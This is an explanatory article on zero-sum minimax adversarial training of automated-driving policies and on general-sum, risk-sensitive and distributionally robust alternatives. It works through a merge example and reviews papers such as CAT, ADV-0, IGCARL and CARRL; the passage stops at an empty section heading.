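# Distributionally robust and risk-sensitive alternatives to zero-sum minimax training of driving policies

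## How driving policies are trained against worst-case traffic

A driving policy is the learned rule that maps what an automated car observes to how it steers, accelerates and brakes. Developers train many of these policies in simulation, often against traffic designed to make the policy fail. This method comes from the theory of zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Dangerous situations are rare on real roads, and simulated opponents can produce them on demand. But a policy trained this way may treat every driver as an opponent, so researchers have proposed other objectives that encourage caution without assuming that other drivers are adversaries. Distributionally robust objectives protect against errors in the model of how people drive, while risk-sensitive objectives give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

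### Policies, simulators and rewards

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a numerical score. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes one such set-up. At each time step, the policy receives a state, consisting of the motion of its own car, the motion of surrounding vehicles and the road layout. It outputs an action, a pair of numbers for acceleration and steering. A simulator then computes the next state and a reward, a number that scores the step. In the paper's experiments, this cycle runs ten times a second over nine-second scenes.

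The reward is where the designer writes down what counts as good driving, and it can be very simple. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT* (short for closed-loop adversarial training), use

R = d − ηc

where d is progress toward the destination, c is 1 if the car hits something and 0 otherwise, and η sets how heavily a collision counts against progress. The rewards of one run add up to its return. Many designers also multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ, a number just below 1, so that the near future counts for more. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return,

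J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E stands for the average over everything that chance decides. The training algorithm runs the policy many times, estimates which small changes to its parameters would raise J, makes those changes and repeats. Some authors work with cost instead, which is reward with its sign reversed, so that lower is better.

### Why ordinary driving logs rarely show a crash

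The simulator also needs other road users, and the simplest source is a recording. Zhang and colleagues took 500 nine-second scenes, or 75 minutes of traffic, from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, and rebuilt them in the open-source simulator MetaDrive. The car never crashed when it followed its recorded path in 100 test scenes.

This is unsurprising given US crash rates. At 30 miles an hour, a vehicle covers less than 40 miles in 75 minutes of traffic. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, estimates in its *Summary of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes* (2025) that there were 6,138,359 police-reported crashes in 2023. That is roughly one per 530,000 vehicle miles, using mileage calculated from the 2023 death count and death rate in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). NHTSA's *Overview of Motor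 Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026) reports 74 injured people per 100 million miles, or one per 1.35 million. The estimated death rate for 2025 is 1.10 per 100 million miles, or one per 91 million.

Collecting more logs helps less than one might expect, because rare events are hard to learn from even when the dataset contains some. Liu and Feng (2024) explain why in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. At each step, the training algorithm estimates the direction of improvement (the gradient) from a batch of samples. If only the safety-critical samples carry information about that direction, the rest average out to zero and add noise. When one sample in N is critical, the variance of the ordinary estimate is at least N times that of an estimate using only the critical samples, under a simplifying independence assumption. The difficulty also grows as the policy improves, since a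 safer policy runs into fewer critical events. In the preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) argue that training needs near misses as well as crashes, so that the gradient reflects both the reward for escaping a collision and the penalty for having one.

Expected return can hide a driving policy's failures. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) point out in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can keep a high average reward despite a large penalty for failure, because failures are so rare.

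### The minimax objective

Adversarial training replaces the recorded traffic, or part of it. The adversary is the learned or computed part of the simulation that picks other road users' behavior, or disturbances such as a push on the steering, so as to make the driving policy do badly. Write ψ for the adversary, Ψ for the set of adversaries the designer allows, and J(π, ψ) for the expected return of policy π in the traffic that ψ produces. Minimax training looks for

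max over π of [ min over ψ in Ψ of J(π, ψ) ]

For each policy, the inner minimization finds the adversary that makes its return J lowest. The outer maximization then chooses the policy whose lowest return is highest. If the formula uses costs instead of rewards, max and min are swapped. The policy maximizes J and the adversary minimizes the same J, so the game is zero-sum, though real traffic may not be.

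Zhang and colleagues require Ψ to match realistic traffic, arguing that the learned policy would otherwise be useless in practice. According to Mei and colleagues, an adversary without such a limit finds crashes that no driver could avoid. The return is then the same large penalty whatever the policy does, so the gradient vanishes, and the policy becomes overly cautious without learning how to avoid an accident. To see how common such scenes were, they tested a rule-based expert driver, with perfect perception and knowledge of where the other vehicles would go, on the output of a pretrained traffic generator. The expert failed on 606 of the generated trajectories, about 4%. After they fine-tuned the generator to prefer solvable scenes, that number fell to 20. Since an adversary picks the most dangerous candidate, the share of unsolvable scenes in actual training may well have been higher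 than 4%.

### The alternating training loop

Solving the minimax problem exactly is out of reach for anything as rich as driving, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible actions. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, settled for an approximation that most later work has built on:

1. Give the policy and the adversary random starting parameters.
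2. Hold the adversary fixed. Run the policy against it, collect the results and update the policy to raise the return. Do this a set number of times.
3. Hold the policy fixed. Run the same pairing and update the adversary to lower the return, again a set number of times.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue until training converges.

The adversary has to keep learning, because a policy that always meets the same opponent could overfit to that opponent's habits.

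Pinto and colleagues tested adversarial training on five simulated control tasks unrelated to driving, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. They argued that errors in a simulator act like extra forces on the machine, so a policy that withstands an adversary's forces should also withstand a wrong friction coefficient. During training, the adversary pushed on the body at chosen points. Over 50 training runs per task, the adversarially trained policies earned more reward on average than ordinary ones in four of the tasks and tied on the pole task, even with the adversary switched off. When only the best run of each method is compared, adversarial training did clearly better on two tasks and slightly worse on two others. The adversarially trained policies also held up better when the experimenters changed mass or friction at test time, which was the kind of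 robustness the method was meant to provide.

When the adversary can apply no force, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. Giving the adversary more force concentrates training on worse outcomes, but too much makes learning unstable, and a strong enough adversary can make the task impossible.

Ma and colleagues applied adversarial training to vehicle control. Their simulated road had three lanes and no other cars, and the adversary disturbed the car's acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum. With strictly opposed rewards, they saw three kinds of failure. Some policies became too conservative. Others lost to the adversary early in training and continued to perform poorly. The adversary also tended to apply the maximum disturbance at every step, and the policy then overfitted to that pattern.

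Zhang and colleagues use an adversary that controls other vehicles. For each training episode, their program draws a logged scene and uses a motion-forecasting network to generate 32 possible futures for one nearby car, each with a probability. It checks each candidate against the policy's last five runs in that scene and selects the one that best combines being plausible with hitting the policy's car. The policy then drives in the altered scene and learns from the result. The adversary is thus a search over a fixed set of candidates, repeated as the policy changes. The search takes about three seconds per scene, compared with two to three minutes for the strongest earlier method they tested, which makes it practical inside a training loop.

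On held-out logged scenes, this training cut the crash rate from 19.9% to 13.4%, with almost no loss of route completion. On scenes altered by the same adversary, the rate fell from 43% to 28%. The result on logged scenes is stronger evidence, because the altered scenes came from the generator the policy had trained on. A cruder adversary that followed hand-written rules also lowered the crash rate on logged scenes, to 15.6%, but route completion dropped from 73% to 62%, so part of the reduction came from the policy completing less of its routes. Even the best of these policies crashed in about one in seven logged scenes, where the recorded drivers had not crashed. Some of these crashes may occur because the replayed cars do not react when the policy departs from the recorded path.

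*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) and *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) still start from the same zero-sum game. The second paper's method, ADV-0, also trains the traffic generator alongside the policy and scores the adversary on the policy's whole return, so the adversary can be rewarded for making the car stall or leave the road as well as for hitting it. Averaged over six learning algorithms, crash rates on logged scenes were 15.9% for ADV-0, 18.3% for the method of Zhang and colleagues and 20.9% for training on replayed logs alone. The gap between the two adversarial methods is about as large as the variation between training runs, though it widens somewhat on altered traffic.

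### Average, worst case and the merge example

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores a driving policy by its average outcome, which requires a probability for each possible outcome, while minimax training scores it by its worst outcome, which requires only a list of what might happen. A designer can also choose a score between the two, such as the average over the worst few percent of outcomes. The following sections cover these intermediate options.

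A small example shows the difference, and its numbers can be reused for every later objective. A car is trying to merge in front of another driver. It can GO, CREEP forward while staying ready to stop, or WAIT for the next gap. The other driver can yield, hold speed or close the gap. The costs are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Action | Other driver yields (0.95) | Holds speed (0.049) | Closes the gap (0.001) | Expected cost | Worst cost |
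|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO | 0 | 10 | 1000 | 1.49 | 1000 |
| CREEP | 2 | 4 | 100 | 2.196 | 100 |
| WAIT | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The expected cost of GO is 0.95 × 0 + 0.049 × 10 + 0.001 × 1000 = 1.49, the lowest of the three, so minimizing expected cost selects GO. Two thirds of that cost comes from the outcome with probability 0.001. Minimax compares only the last column and selects WAIT. It does not use the probabilities, so it would still select WAIT if drivers closed the gap once in a billion merges, and its choice would change only if that behavior were removed from the list.

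The example also shows that the basic alternating loop does not guarantee that training stays at WAIT, the minimax solution. If the policy starts at GO, the adversary learns to close the gap, and the policy switches to WAIT. The policy's loss is then 5 under all three adversary behaviors, so the adversary's training no longer favors any of them. If the adversary drifts back to yielding, GO becomes the best response again and the cycle repeats.

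### Chance and ignorance

The three probabilities at the top of the table are a nominal model, which is the best available probability model of how human road users behave. It is usually learned from driving logs. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the nominal model is the motion-forecasting network.

If the nominal model is exactly right, about one merge in a thousand will go badly, and nobody can predict which one. This randomness is in the world itself, so more data does not remove it. A designer may still dislike GO, because a loss of 1000 could be unacceptable even at those odds.

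Uncertainty about the probabilities is a separate problem. The 0.001 probability of meeting a gap-closing driver is only an estimate. If it were correct, a log of 1,000 merges would contain one such driver on average, and none about 37% of the time. Suppose the true probability is 0.002 and the probability of yielding falls to 0.949 to compensate. The average loss is then 2.49 for GO and 2.294 for CREEP, so minimizing average loss now favors CREEP. The preferred action changes at a probability of about 0.0018, less than double the original estimate, and 1,000 merges are too few to distinguish 0.001 from 0.002 reliably. More data would help, but events as rare as those in the crash statistics would require a very large amount.

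Liu and Feng observe that overestimating the probability of dangerous behavior makes a car too conservative, while underestimating it leads to unexpected failures. In the merge example, a designer who put the chance of a closed gap above about 3% would choose WAIT even when considering only the average outcome.

Training for average performance "assumes a known distribution", as Pinto and colleagues object, so it ignores uncertainty about that distribution. They train against an adversary instead. This minimax training doesn't need probabilities, but it also discards well-supported knowledge about them, such as the fact that most drivers yield. The theory behind ADV-0 keeps more of that knowledge. It treats real traffic as an unknown distribution within a limited distance of the learned traffic model, and the designer must choose that limit.

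## Is traffic a zero-sum game?

In minimax training, the adversary's return is the negative of the policy's. As a description of traffic, this means that another driver gains whatever the policy's car loses, even when the two collide. Very few drivers have such preferences, so traffic is not a zero-sum game. That alone does not settle whether a designer should train a policy as if it were.

### What the other driver stands to lose

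Traffic is not a zero-sum game, because drivers share an interest in avoiding a crash. The two players in a zero-sum game rank all outcomes in opposite orders, so they can never both want to avoid the same outcome. Traffic is a general-sum game, in which players have their own payoffs and can gain or lose together.

So far, the merge example has included only the costs to the policy's car. The table below adds invented costs for the other driver. In each cell, the first number is the cost to the policy's car and the second is the cost to the other driver.

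| Policy's car | Other driver yields | Holds speed | Closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO | 0 / 2 | 10 / 10 | 1000 / 1000 |
| CREEP | 2 / 2 | 4 / 1 | 100 / 100 |
| WAIT | 5 / 2 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 1 |

The other driver loses 2 by slowing down to yield, and both drivers lose 1000 in a crash. In the zero-sum version, the second number in each cell would be the negative of the first, so the other driver would gain 1000 from a crash.

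Once the two drivers have their own costs, two pairs of actions are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither driver can do better by changing its action alone. In one, the policy's car goes and the other driver yields. In the other, the car creeps and the other driver holds speed. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other gives way, but both prefer either one to a crash, so they have a reason to coordinate.

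Turn signals, eye contact and a flash of the headlights help drivers settle on one of the two. In a zero-sum game these signals would be useless to the receiver, because an opponent would send whatever message did the most damage. A policy trained only against such an opponent gains nothing from learning what a flash of the headlights means.

The zero-sum version has a different solution, in which the car waits, the adversary is ready to close the gap, and the cost is 5. But in all three rows of the table, closing the gap is worse for the other driver than holding speed, so the car is waiting because of a move that an attentive, self-interested driver would never make.

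Replacing the hostile driver with a perfectly sensible one would be a mistake, though. A policy that assumed the other driver would act on the second number in each cell would choose GO and expect a cost of 0. Under the nominal model, about one driver in a thousand closes the gap anyway. That driver may have looked away, misjudged the distance or never seen the car, and so acted against their own ordinary interests by mistake. A general-sum game between faultless players leaves such drivers out, which makes the merge look safer than it is.

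### What the worst case buys

Defenders of minimax training can reply that the adversary is meant to find the policy's weak points, not to model a real driver. V(π) denotes the inner minimum in the minimax formula, which is the lowest return of policy π against any adversary in the allowed set Ψ.

By definition, J(π, ψ) is at least V(π) for every ψ in Ψ. The inequality holds whether the other driver is malicious, drunk, distracted or in a hurry. It also holds for any mixture of these drivers, because an average of returns that are all at least V(π) is also at least V(π). In the merge example, the loss from WAIT is at most 5 for any driver or mixture of drivers.

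Control engineers have long reasoned like this. Ma and colleagues trace their work to robust control, which guarantees that a machine stays stable under any disturbance up to a stated size. Engineers accept this approach even though disturbances such as gusts of wind have no motive for overturning an aircraft.

The reply answers the objection in its simplest form. Drivers are not opponents, so traffic is not a zero-sum game. A designer can still train a policy against the worst case without believing that it is. But the worst-case guarantee holds only under certain conditions and has drawbacks, and the choice of objective matters because of them.

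The guarantee covers only the behaviors in Ψ. If the designer leaves out closing the gap, perhaps because it never occurred in the logs, the worst costs are 10 for GO, 4 for CREEP and 5 for WAIT. Minimax then selects CREEP, with a guaranteed cost of at most 4, but the actual cost is 100 if a driver closes the gap.

Making Ψ as large as possible would leave the minimax guarantee true but useless. If Ψ included a fourth kind of driver, who hits the policy's car whatever it does, at a cost of 1000, then GO, CREEP and WAIT would all have a worst-case cost of 1000, and the minimax criterion would rank them equally.

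Another condition is that training must find the worst adversary. In practice, the alternating loop finds a damaging adversary but does not prove that it is the worst. A policy's score against its training adversary is therefore an optimistic estimate of V(π). CAT, a method from Zhang, Li and colleagues, searches 32 candidate futures for one nearby car, so even a perfect search of those candidates could miss a worse future outside the set.

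A minimax policy gives up every plan that relies on other people. GO has an expected cost of 1.49 because 95% of drivers yield, while WAIT has a cost of 5, so guarding against the worst case adds 3.51 to the expected cost of each merge. A minimax policy that decides one gap at a time would choose WAIT whenever the driver behind could close the gap, and in dense traffic it might never merge. Human drivers get through dense traffic by edging forward and letting others respond. A minimax policy has to reject this, however reliably others respond, because the outcome is bad if they don't.

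The drawback of treating traffic as a zero-sum game grows when the adversary controls several cars, because they then work together to make one particular vehicle fail. Real drivers may each make a mistake, but they do not coordinate their mistakes.

### A bonus for gentler disturbances

Several groups have tried to keep the search for weak points while giving the adversary a payoff of its own. Ma and colleagues made an early attempt on their empty simulated road, where the adversary disturbs the car's controls. After the three failures they had seen with strictly opposed rewards, they changed the adversary's reward to

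r₂ = −r₁ + r_c

where r₁ is the policy's reward and r_c is what they call a cooperative reward. The adversary received a bonus of 3 whenever its steering disturbance stayed below the maximum, and another 3 for acceleration.

The bonus was expected to adjust the difficulty automatically. Early in training, the policy drives so badly that weak and strong disturbances do similar damage. The adversary therefore does best by keeping its disturbances weak and collecting the bonus. As the policy improves, weak disturbances stop hurting it, and the adversary earns more by using stronger ones and giving up part of the bonus.

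The experiment compared five policies. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other four each paired one of two training methods with either a zero-sum or a cooperative payoff. The first method was the alternating loop of Pinto and colleagues. The second was neural fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against the average of its opponent's past behavior instead of the latest version. Averaging helps against cycling like that in the merge example, because a brief change in the opponent's behavior hardly alters the average.

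Each policy then drove 500 test runs. The tests included heavy-tailed random disturbances, an adversary newly trained against the finished policy, a limit on how quickly the steering could turn, and changes to the distance between the axles. Most of the adversarially trained policies did worse than the ordinary one in both safety and efficiency. The exception was the policy trained by fictitious self-play with the cooperative reward. It had no collisions under either the heavy-tailed disturbances or the newly trained adversary, and it was safer than the ordinary policy when the vehicle's dynamics changed, though its reward was slightly lower.

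This is weaker support for general-sum payoffs than it may seem. The bonus improved results under both training methods in some tests, but only the combination of the bonus and averaging beat ordinary training overall. Ma and colleagues also chose the value 3 after trying several, while the zero-sum version had no comparable setting to tune. The bonus rewards keeping disturbances to a car's controls small, which doesn't represent anything a driver wants, and a "collision" in the experiment meant running off the road. The experiment tests how to keep training from collapsing, and its result would be just as interesting if real traffic were zero-sum.

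### Drivers who misjudge the car

The original objection applies more directly to adversaries that drive the surrounding cars. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained surrounding vehicles on an adversarial reward and found that they lowered the scores of both rule-based drivers and a cooperative multi-agent policy. Those lower scores don't show whether a policy learns anything useful from such opponents.

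Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow*, argue that zero-sum payoffs make the other cars behave unreasonably. An attacking car may rush into the opposite lane and hit the policy's car head-on, ignoring rules that the policy has to obey. Some earlier methods had softened the attack by having each attacking car i maximize

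−R₁ + αRᵢ

where R₁ is the reward of the policy's car, Rᵢ is the attacker's reward for driving well itself, and α sets how much that counts. At α = 0 the game is zero-sum.

Adding αRᵢ is closely related to limiting Ψ. An adversary that maximizes this sum is also the most damaging of all those that score at least as well on Rᵢ, since a more damaging one among them would have a higher sum. The designer has in effect excluded drivers who do too badly by their own standard, so the guarantee no longer covers someone who ruins his own trip along with the policy's.

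In the version that Zhang, Xue and colleagues describe, Rᵢ rewards speed and penalizes leaving the road or the correct lane, but it omits the penalty for collisions. These attackers have goals of their own but still lose nothing in a crash, which is the feature that made the zero-sum payoff implausible.

Their own method works in two stages. The first stage trains a whole population of simulated cars to share the road. Each car has a social value orientation, a term from psychology for how a person weighs their own benefit against that of others. The researchers express it as an angle c and give car i the reward

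cos(c) × (its own reward) + sin(c) × (the average reward of the others)

At an angle of 0°, the car optimizes only its own reward; at 45°, it weights its own reward and the other cars' rewards equally; and at 90°, it optimizes only the other cars' rewards. Every car also receives the angles of the cars around it, so it can predict which ones are likely to give way. Collisions do affect these rewards.

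In the second stage, the researchers freeze the way the background cars drive and add an adversary. It can only give those cars a false value for the orientation of the policy's car, so that they treat it as more or less considerate than it is. The adversary's payoff is still −R₁, so this upper level of the method is still a zero-sum game. But the background cars drive to reach their destinations and avoid crashing, and they do harm by misjudging the policy's car. In one simulated merge, the policy's car cut into a gap as it had done successfully before, and the misled car behind failed to yield and hit it.

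Misleading the background cars was a mild attack. The researchers tested four policies, all trained without an adversary, at an intersection, a bottleneck, a merge and a roundabout, with 2,000 runs for each combination. Misled cars lowered the success rate by 1 to 6 percentage points, while direct attackers, modeled on an earlier method called FailMaker, lowered it by 21 to 89 points. At the bottleneck, the best of the four policies succeeded in 91.2% of runs in ordinary simulated traffic, 85.2% among misled cars and 2.4% among direct attackers.

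Training with the mild attack also produced the better policy. In tests with four kinds of non-adversarial traffic, the policy trained among misled drivers had the highest success rate in all four road layouts. The policy trained against direct attackers transferred worst, because training against overwhelming opponents had left it unprepared for drivers who respond normally.

However, the comparison is less controlled than these results suggest. FailMaker originally used one or two attacking cars, and Zhang, Xue and colleagues extended it to all the background traffic so that every method had the same number of vehicles. The two kinds of traffic also differ in whether the other driver is penalized for a crash, whether the adversary controls cars or only misinforms them, and whether the cars learned to cooperate beforehand. Testing FailMaker with the collision penalty restored would have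 isolated the first difference, the one the zero-sum argument is about.

Some of the benefit also came from the cooperative traffic. Even without an adversary, policies trained in traffic that flowed better generally did better in unfamiliar traffic. Adding the misleading adversary raised success further in every layout. However, one of the four kinds of test traffic used the same frozen drivers as training, but gave them correct information. All four were simulated, so the experiment cannot show whether real drivers misjudge automated cars in similar ways.

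### When the adversary attacks the sensors

Two more recent driving methods are presented as general-sum games, but their adversaries corrupt what the policy's car observes instead of driving other cars. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced IGCARL, and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) followed it with CARRL. Both use an unprotected left turn across oncoming traffic in the traffic simulator SUMO. The policy controls only the car's acceleration, and it observes the car's speed and heading and the positions and movements of the six nearest vehicles.

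In IGCARL's attack, the adversary first chooses a target acceleration for the car, such as speeding up when the car should brake. An algorithm then looks for small changes to the numbers the policy observes, none larger than a limit ε, that make the policy choose something close to that acceleration. The adversary receives a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Because this reward depends on the whole run, the adversary can learn a series of small changes that lead to a crash several seconds later.

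Fan and colleagues also constrain the policy. When its readings are correct, its actions must have a low risk of collision, as estimated by the adversary's value function. It must also act in nearly the same way when the readings are corrupted.

IGCARL's headline result is a success rate at least 27.9% higher than that of earlier methods. This is the relative difference under the strongest attack, where IGCARL succeeded in 87.2% of runs and DARRL, an earlier robust method, in 68.2%. Under the middle-strength attack, the rates were 74.5% and 57.3%. Under the weakest attack, IGCARL succeeded in 96% of runs, compared with 97.4% for DARRL and 99.2% for a standard algorithm with no special protection.

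CARRL adds a limit on how often the adversary can interfere, allowing it to corrupt at most five steps in a run of up to 30. The adversary therefore has to learn when to attack as well as how. Attacks this rare produce little training data, so Wei and colleagues store the attacked steps separately and draw half of each training batch from them. At the strongest of three attack levels, CARRL's policy crashed in 38.7% of runs, compared with 61.3% for the best alternative. This gap of 22.66 percentage points is the smallest improvement that Wei and colleagues claim, and the gap was larger at both weaker levels. At the weakest, the crash rates were 3.7% and 31.8%.

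The CARRL policy was safe partly because it drove slowly. Without any attack, it averaged 11 meters per second, about 15% slower than a standard policy that also completed every run without a crash.

These results provide little evidence about traffic, because the surrounding cars follow ordinary simulated driving rules throughout. The policy crashes because someone has tampered with what it perceives of the road, and learning to resist that tampering does not teach it what to do when a real driver closes a gap. The objection to zero-sum training is also weakest here, since a person who tampers with sensors may want a crash and does not have to be in either car.

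The experiments also don't show that changing the payoff helped. IGCARL changed the payoff, the adversary's planning and the constraints on the policy together. CARRL compared its limited attacks with unlimited ones, but it used the collision-only payoff in both. The results also vary between the two papers for reasons unrelated to payoffs. With no attack, DARRL succeeded in 98.5% of runs in the first paper and 81.7% in the second. That gap is nearly as large as the advantage over DARRL that Fan and colleagues report under the strongest attack.

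### What should the adversary want?

A driving policy's reward usually covers speed and comfort as well as safety. The argument for a collision-only payoff is that an adversary minimizing the whole reward may focus on making the ride slow or jerky instead of searching for crashes. Fan and colleagues make this argument, as do Wei and colleagues.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* takes the opposite side and defends ADV-0's use of the full return. It argues that an adversary that seeks only collisions overlooks other failures, such as leaving the road, and that the policy can overfit to particular kinds of crash. It adds that such an adversary tends to become so aggressive that it overwhelms the policy and destabilizes training.

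Both sides can be right, because the answer depends on how the reward weighs a crash. In the experiments of Fan and colleagues, the policy earns up to 1 per step for speed and loses 1 for a collision. If a car traveling at full speed crashes halfway through a 30-step run and the run ends, the policy loses the penalty of 1 plus the 15 it would still have earned, or 16 in total. Keeping the car standing still from the start would take away 30, so an adversary trained to minimize the total reward would reduce it more by stalling the car than by causing that crash.

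If the penalty were 1000 instead of 1, the policy would lose 1015 for the crash and still lose 30 for the stall. The adversary would then do better by causing the crash, even though it would still be trained to minimize the policy's reward. A reward that penalizes a stall more than a crash is also a poor one for training the policy, which will accept some risk of collision to avoid delay. Giving the adversary a separate payoff hides this problem without fixing it.

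A test in the ADV-0 paper comes close to settling the question for its own set-up. The test changed only the measure used to rank the adversary's candidate trajectories. Policies trained with a collision-only measure crashed slightly more often, in 27.0% of test runs, compared with 25.4% for a measure that combined progress and collisions and 24.0% for ADV-0's usual estimate of the full return.

The 3-point difference is not much larger than the typical spread between training runs, about 2.4 points in the paper's main experiments. A coarse measure of collisions may also explain it more simply than a narrow goal does. If the measure records only whether a collision occurs, many candidates tie and the adversary has little to learn from. A graded measure, such as impact speed or how narrowly the cars missed, would give much more information while still concerning only crashes.

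The paper's evidence on stability weighs against its argument. In a longer test of two million steps, none of the five runs diverged for ADV-0 or for CAT, whose adversary seeks collisions, though CAT's results varied a little more between runs than ADV-0's. CAT also favors trajectories that are plausible under its traffic model, which may keep the adversary from overwhelming the policy.

Mei and colleagues, whose group overlaps with the one behind ADV-0, give a third answer. Their adversary should look for scenes in which the current policy does badly but some other policy could do well. For a generated scene φ, they minimize J(π, φ) on the condition that

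max over all policies π′ of J(π′, φ) ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum safe return. This deals with the driver who hits the car whatever it does. No policy can reach δ against such a driver, so the scene drops out, and the worst costs in the merge example go back to 1000, 100 and 5.

Nobody can check every possible policy, so Mei and colleagues count a scene as solvable if the rule-based expert driver described earlier can solve it. A better driver might still solve a scene that the expert fails, and the filter would then remove the kind of case that a policy most needs to learn. Their full method cut the number of training steps by up to 40.6%, but it also chooses scenes to match the policy's current ability, so the saving can't be credited to filtering for solvable scenes alone.

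An experiment to decide between the payoffs would vary only the adversary's payoff and keep the same learning algorithm, traffic model, limits on the adversary's actions and amount of training. One group of policies would train against an adversary that minimizes the full return. A second would face one that seeks only collisions, scored on a graded scale. A third would face one that is also penalized for its own crashes, which none of the studies above tested separately. All three groups would train once with a light crash penalty in the policy's reward and once with a heavy one. The adversaries would have to drive cars, because sensor attacks could give a different answer.

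The tests should use traffic that none of the adversaries generated, with other cars that react to the policy. They should count crashes, departures from the road and stalls separately, and compare policies at similar speeds, since slower cars usually crash less. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between crash rates of 24% and 27%, at the usual 5% significance level, would require roughly 3,300 independent test scenes per group and enough training runs to average out the variation between runs.

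If Fan and colleagues are right, policies trained against the full-return adversary should crash more often, especially when the crash penalty is small. If the argument for ADV-0 is right, policies trained against the collision-only adversary should leave the road more often, and more of their training runs should fail. If the better adversary depends on the size of the penalty, designers would do better to correct the policy's reward before giving the adversary a different one.

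## Building an uncertainty set around a learned model of human drivers

Changing the adversary's payoff leaves open how far its traffic may depart from ordinary driving. An uncertainty set puts a number on that departure. The designer starts from the nominal model p̂ and gathers around it every probability model p that is close enough to be believable:

P = { p : D(p, p̂) ≤ δ }

Here D is a measure of distance between probability distributions and δ is the radius. A distributionally robust policy has the lowest expected cost under the worst model in the set:

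min over π of [ max over p in P of E_p[cost of π] ]

At δ = 0 this is the ordinary expected cost. If the radius δ is large enough to include every distribution, it becomes minimax over the listed behaviors. The next section explains how to find the worst model during training. Before that search, the designer has to choose a nominal model, decide which part of it may vary, pick a distance measure and set the radius.

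### The nominal model and what may vary

The nominal model can be anything from a table of frequencies to a motion-forecasting network, but it has to supply probabilities. A network that predicts only the most likely path is unsuitable because it provides no probabilities to reweight.

*Safe Interactive Motion Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Optimal Control* (Börve, Murgovski and colleagues, 2025) separates uncertainty about people's motion, such as whether someone is moving at 1.0 or 1.1 meters per second, from uncertainty about their decisions, such as whether a driver will stop at an intersection or go through. Its uncertainty sets cover decisions by letting the probability of the driver's next maneuver vary. Zhang, Pantazis and colleagues do the same for an intersection without signals. Their motion predictor assigns a higher probability to the other driver yielding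 than to the driver asserting priority, and their planner prepares a branch for each case, allowing for error in the two probabilities.

A designer can instead let the probabilities of whole trajectories vary, such as those of CAT's 32 candidate futures. A third option is to let the mix of driver types vary, such as the shares of attentive, hurried and distracted drivers. Each simulated driver then behaves consistently with one type for the whole encounter.

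The same radius has very different effects depending on whether it applies to each step or to the whole scene, so a radius is hard to interpret without that information. Suppose a driver has a 0.001 chance of doing something dangerous at each step of a nine-second scene with ten steps per second. The chance of at least one such event is 8.6%. If the adversary may add 0.01 to the chance at every step, this rises to 63%. If it may add 0.01 only to the chance for the scene as a whole, this rises to 9.6%.

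### Four distances

In the table below, pᵢ is the probability of behavior i under the alternative model and p̂ᵢ is its probability under the nominal model.

| Distance | Formula | Can the adversary use behavior with nominal probability zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ Σ \|pᵢ − p̂ᵢ\| | Yes, with probability up to δ |
| KL divergence | Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p̂ᵢ) | No |
| χ² (chi-squared) | Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)² / p̂ᵢ | No |
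| Wasserstein | min Σ γᵢⱼ d(i, j), where γᵢⱼ is the probability moved from i to j | Yes, if the behavior is close enough to a likely one |

Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one model into the other, regardless of where it goes. In the merge example, moving 1% of drivers from yielding to holding speed is a change of 0.01, and so is moving them from yielding to closing the gap.

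KL divergence and χ² measure changes relative to the nominal probability. Closing the gap was rare, so the move to it is 16 times as large as the move to holding speed by KL and 47 times as large by χ². Both distances become infinite if p gives any weight to a behavior that p̂ rules out, so an adversary with a finite limit on either one can only raise the probability of hazards that p̂ already allows.

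KL and χ² sets differ in how far they let the adversary raise the probability of behavior that is very rare in the nominal model. At a KL radius of 0.01, the adversary can raise a probability of 0.001 to about 0.008 and a probability of one in a million to about 0.0016, so a thousandfold drop in nominal probability lowers the limit only about fivefold. At a χ² radius of 0.01, the limits are about 0.0042 and 0.0001, a fortyfold drop. A KL set around a network that gives every maneuver some small probability therefore lets the adversary make rare maneuvers much more likely, but if the nominal model is built from raw counts, the adversary cannot give any probability to maneuvers missing from the log.

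The order of the two models in the KL formula also matters, because "KL set" can refer to either order and only one allows unseen maneuvers. Written the other way round, as Σ p̂ᵢ ln(p̂ᵢ / pᵢ), the divergence ignores behaviors for which p̂ᵢ is zero. The adversary can then give them a total probability of up to 1 − e^(−δ), or about 1% at a radius of 0.01.

The Wasserstein distance also requires a distance d between behaviors. A designer might place yielding, holding speed and closing the gap on a line, one unit apart. Making a driver who holds speed close the gap then uses half as much of the radius as making a yielding driver do so. For the policy that chooses GO, the first change raises the cost by 990 per unit of distance and the second by 500, so the adversary first changes the drivers who hold speed. With continuous trajectories, it can also shift a logged path half a meter sideways to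 produce one that is not in the logs. This is a natural way to represent small errors in position and timing, but its usefulness depends on d. If d compares only positions, it does not distinguish an inattentive driver from an attentive one until they need to brake.

None of the four distances lets the adversary use behavior missing from the designer's list, such as reversing. Minimax training has the same limitation.

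### The merge example under total variation

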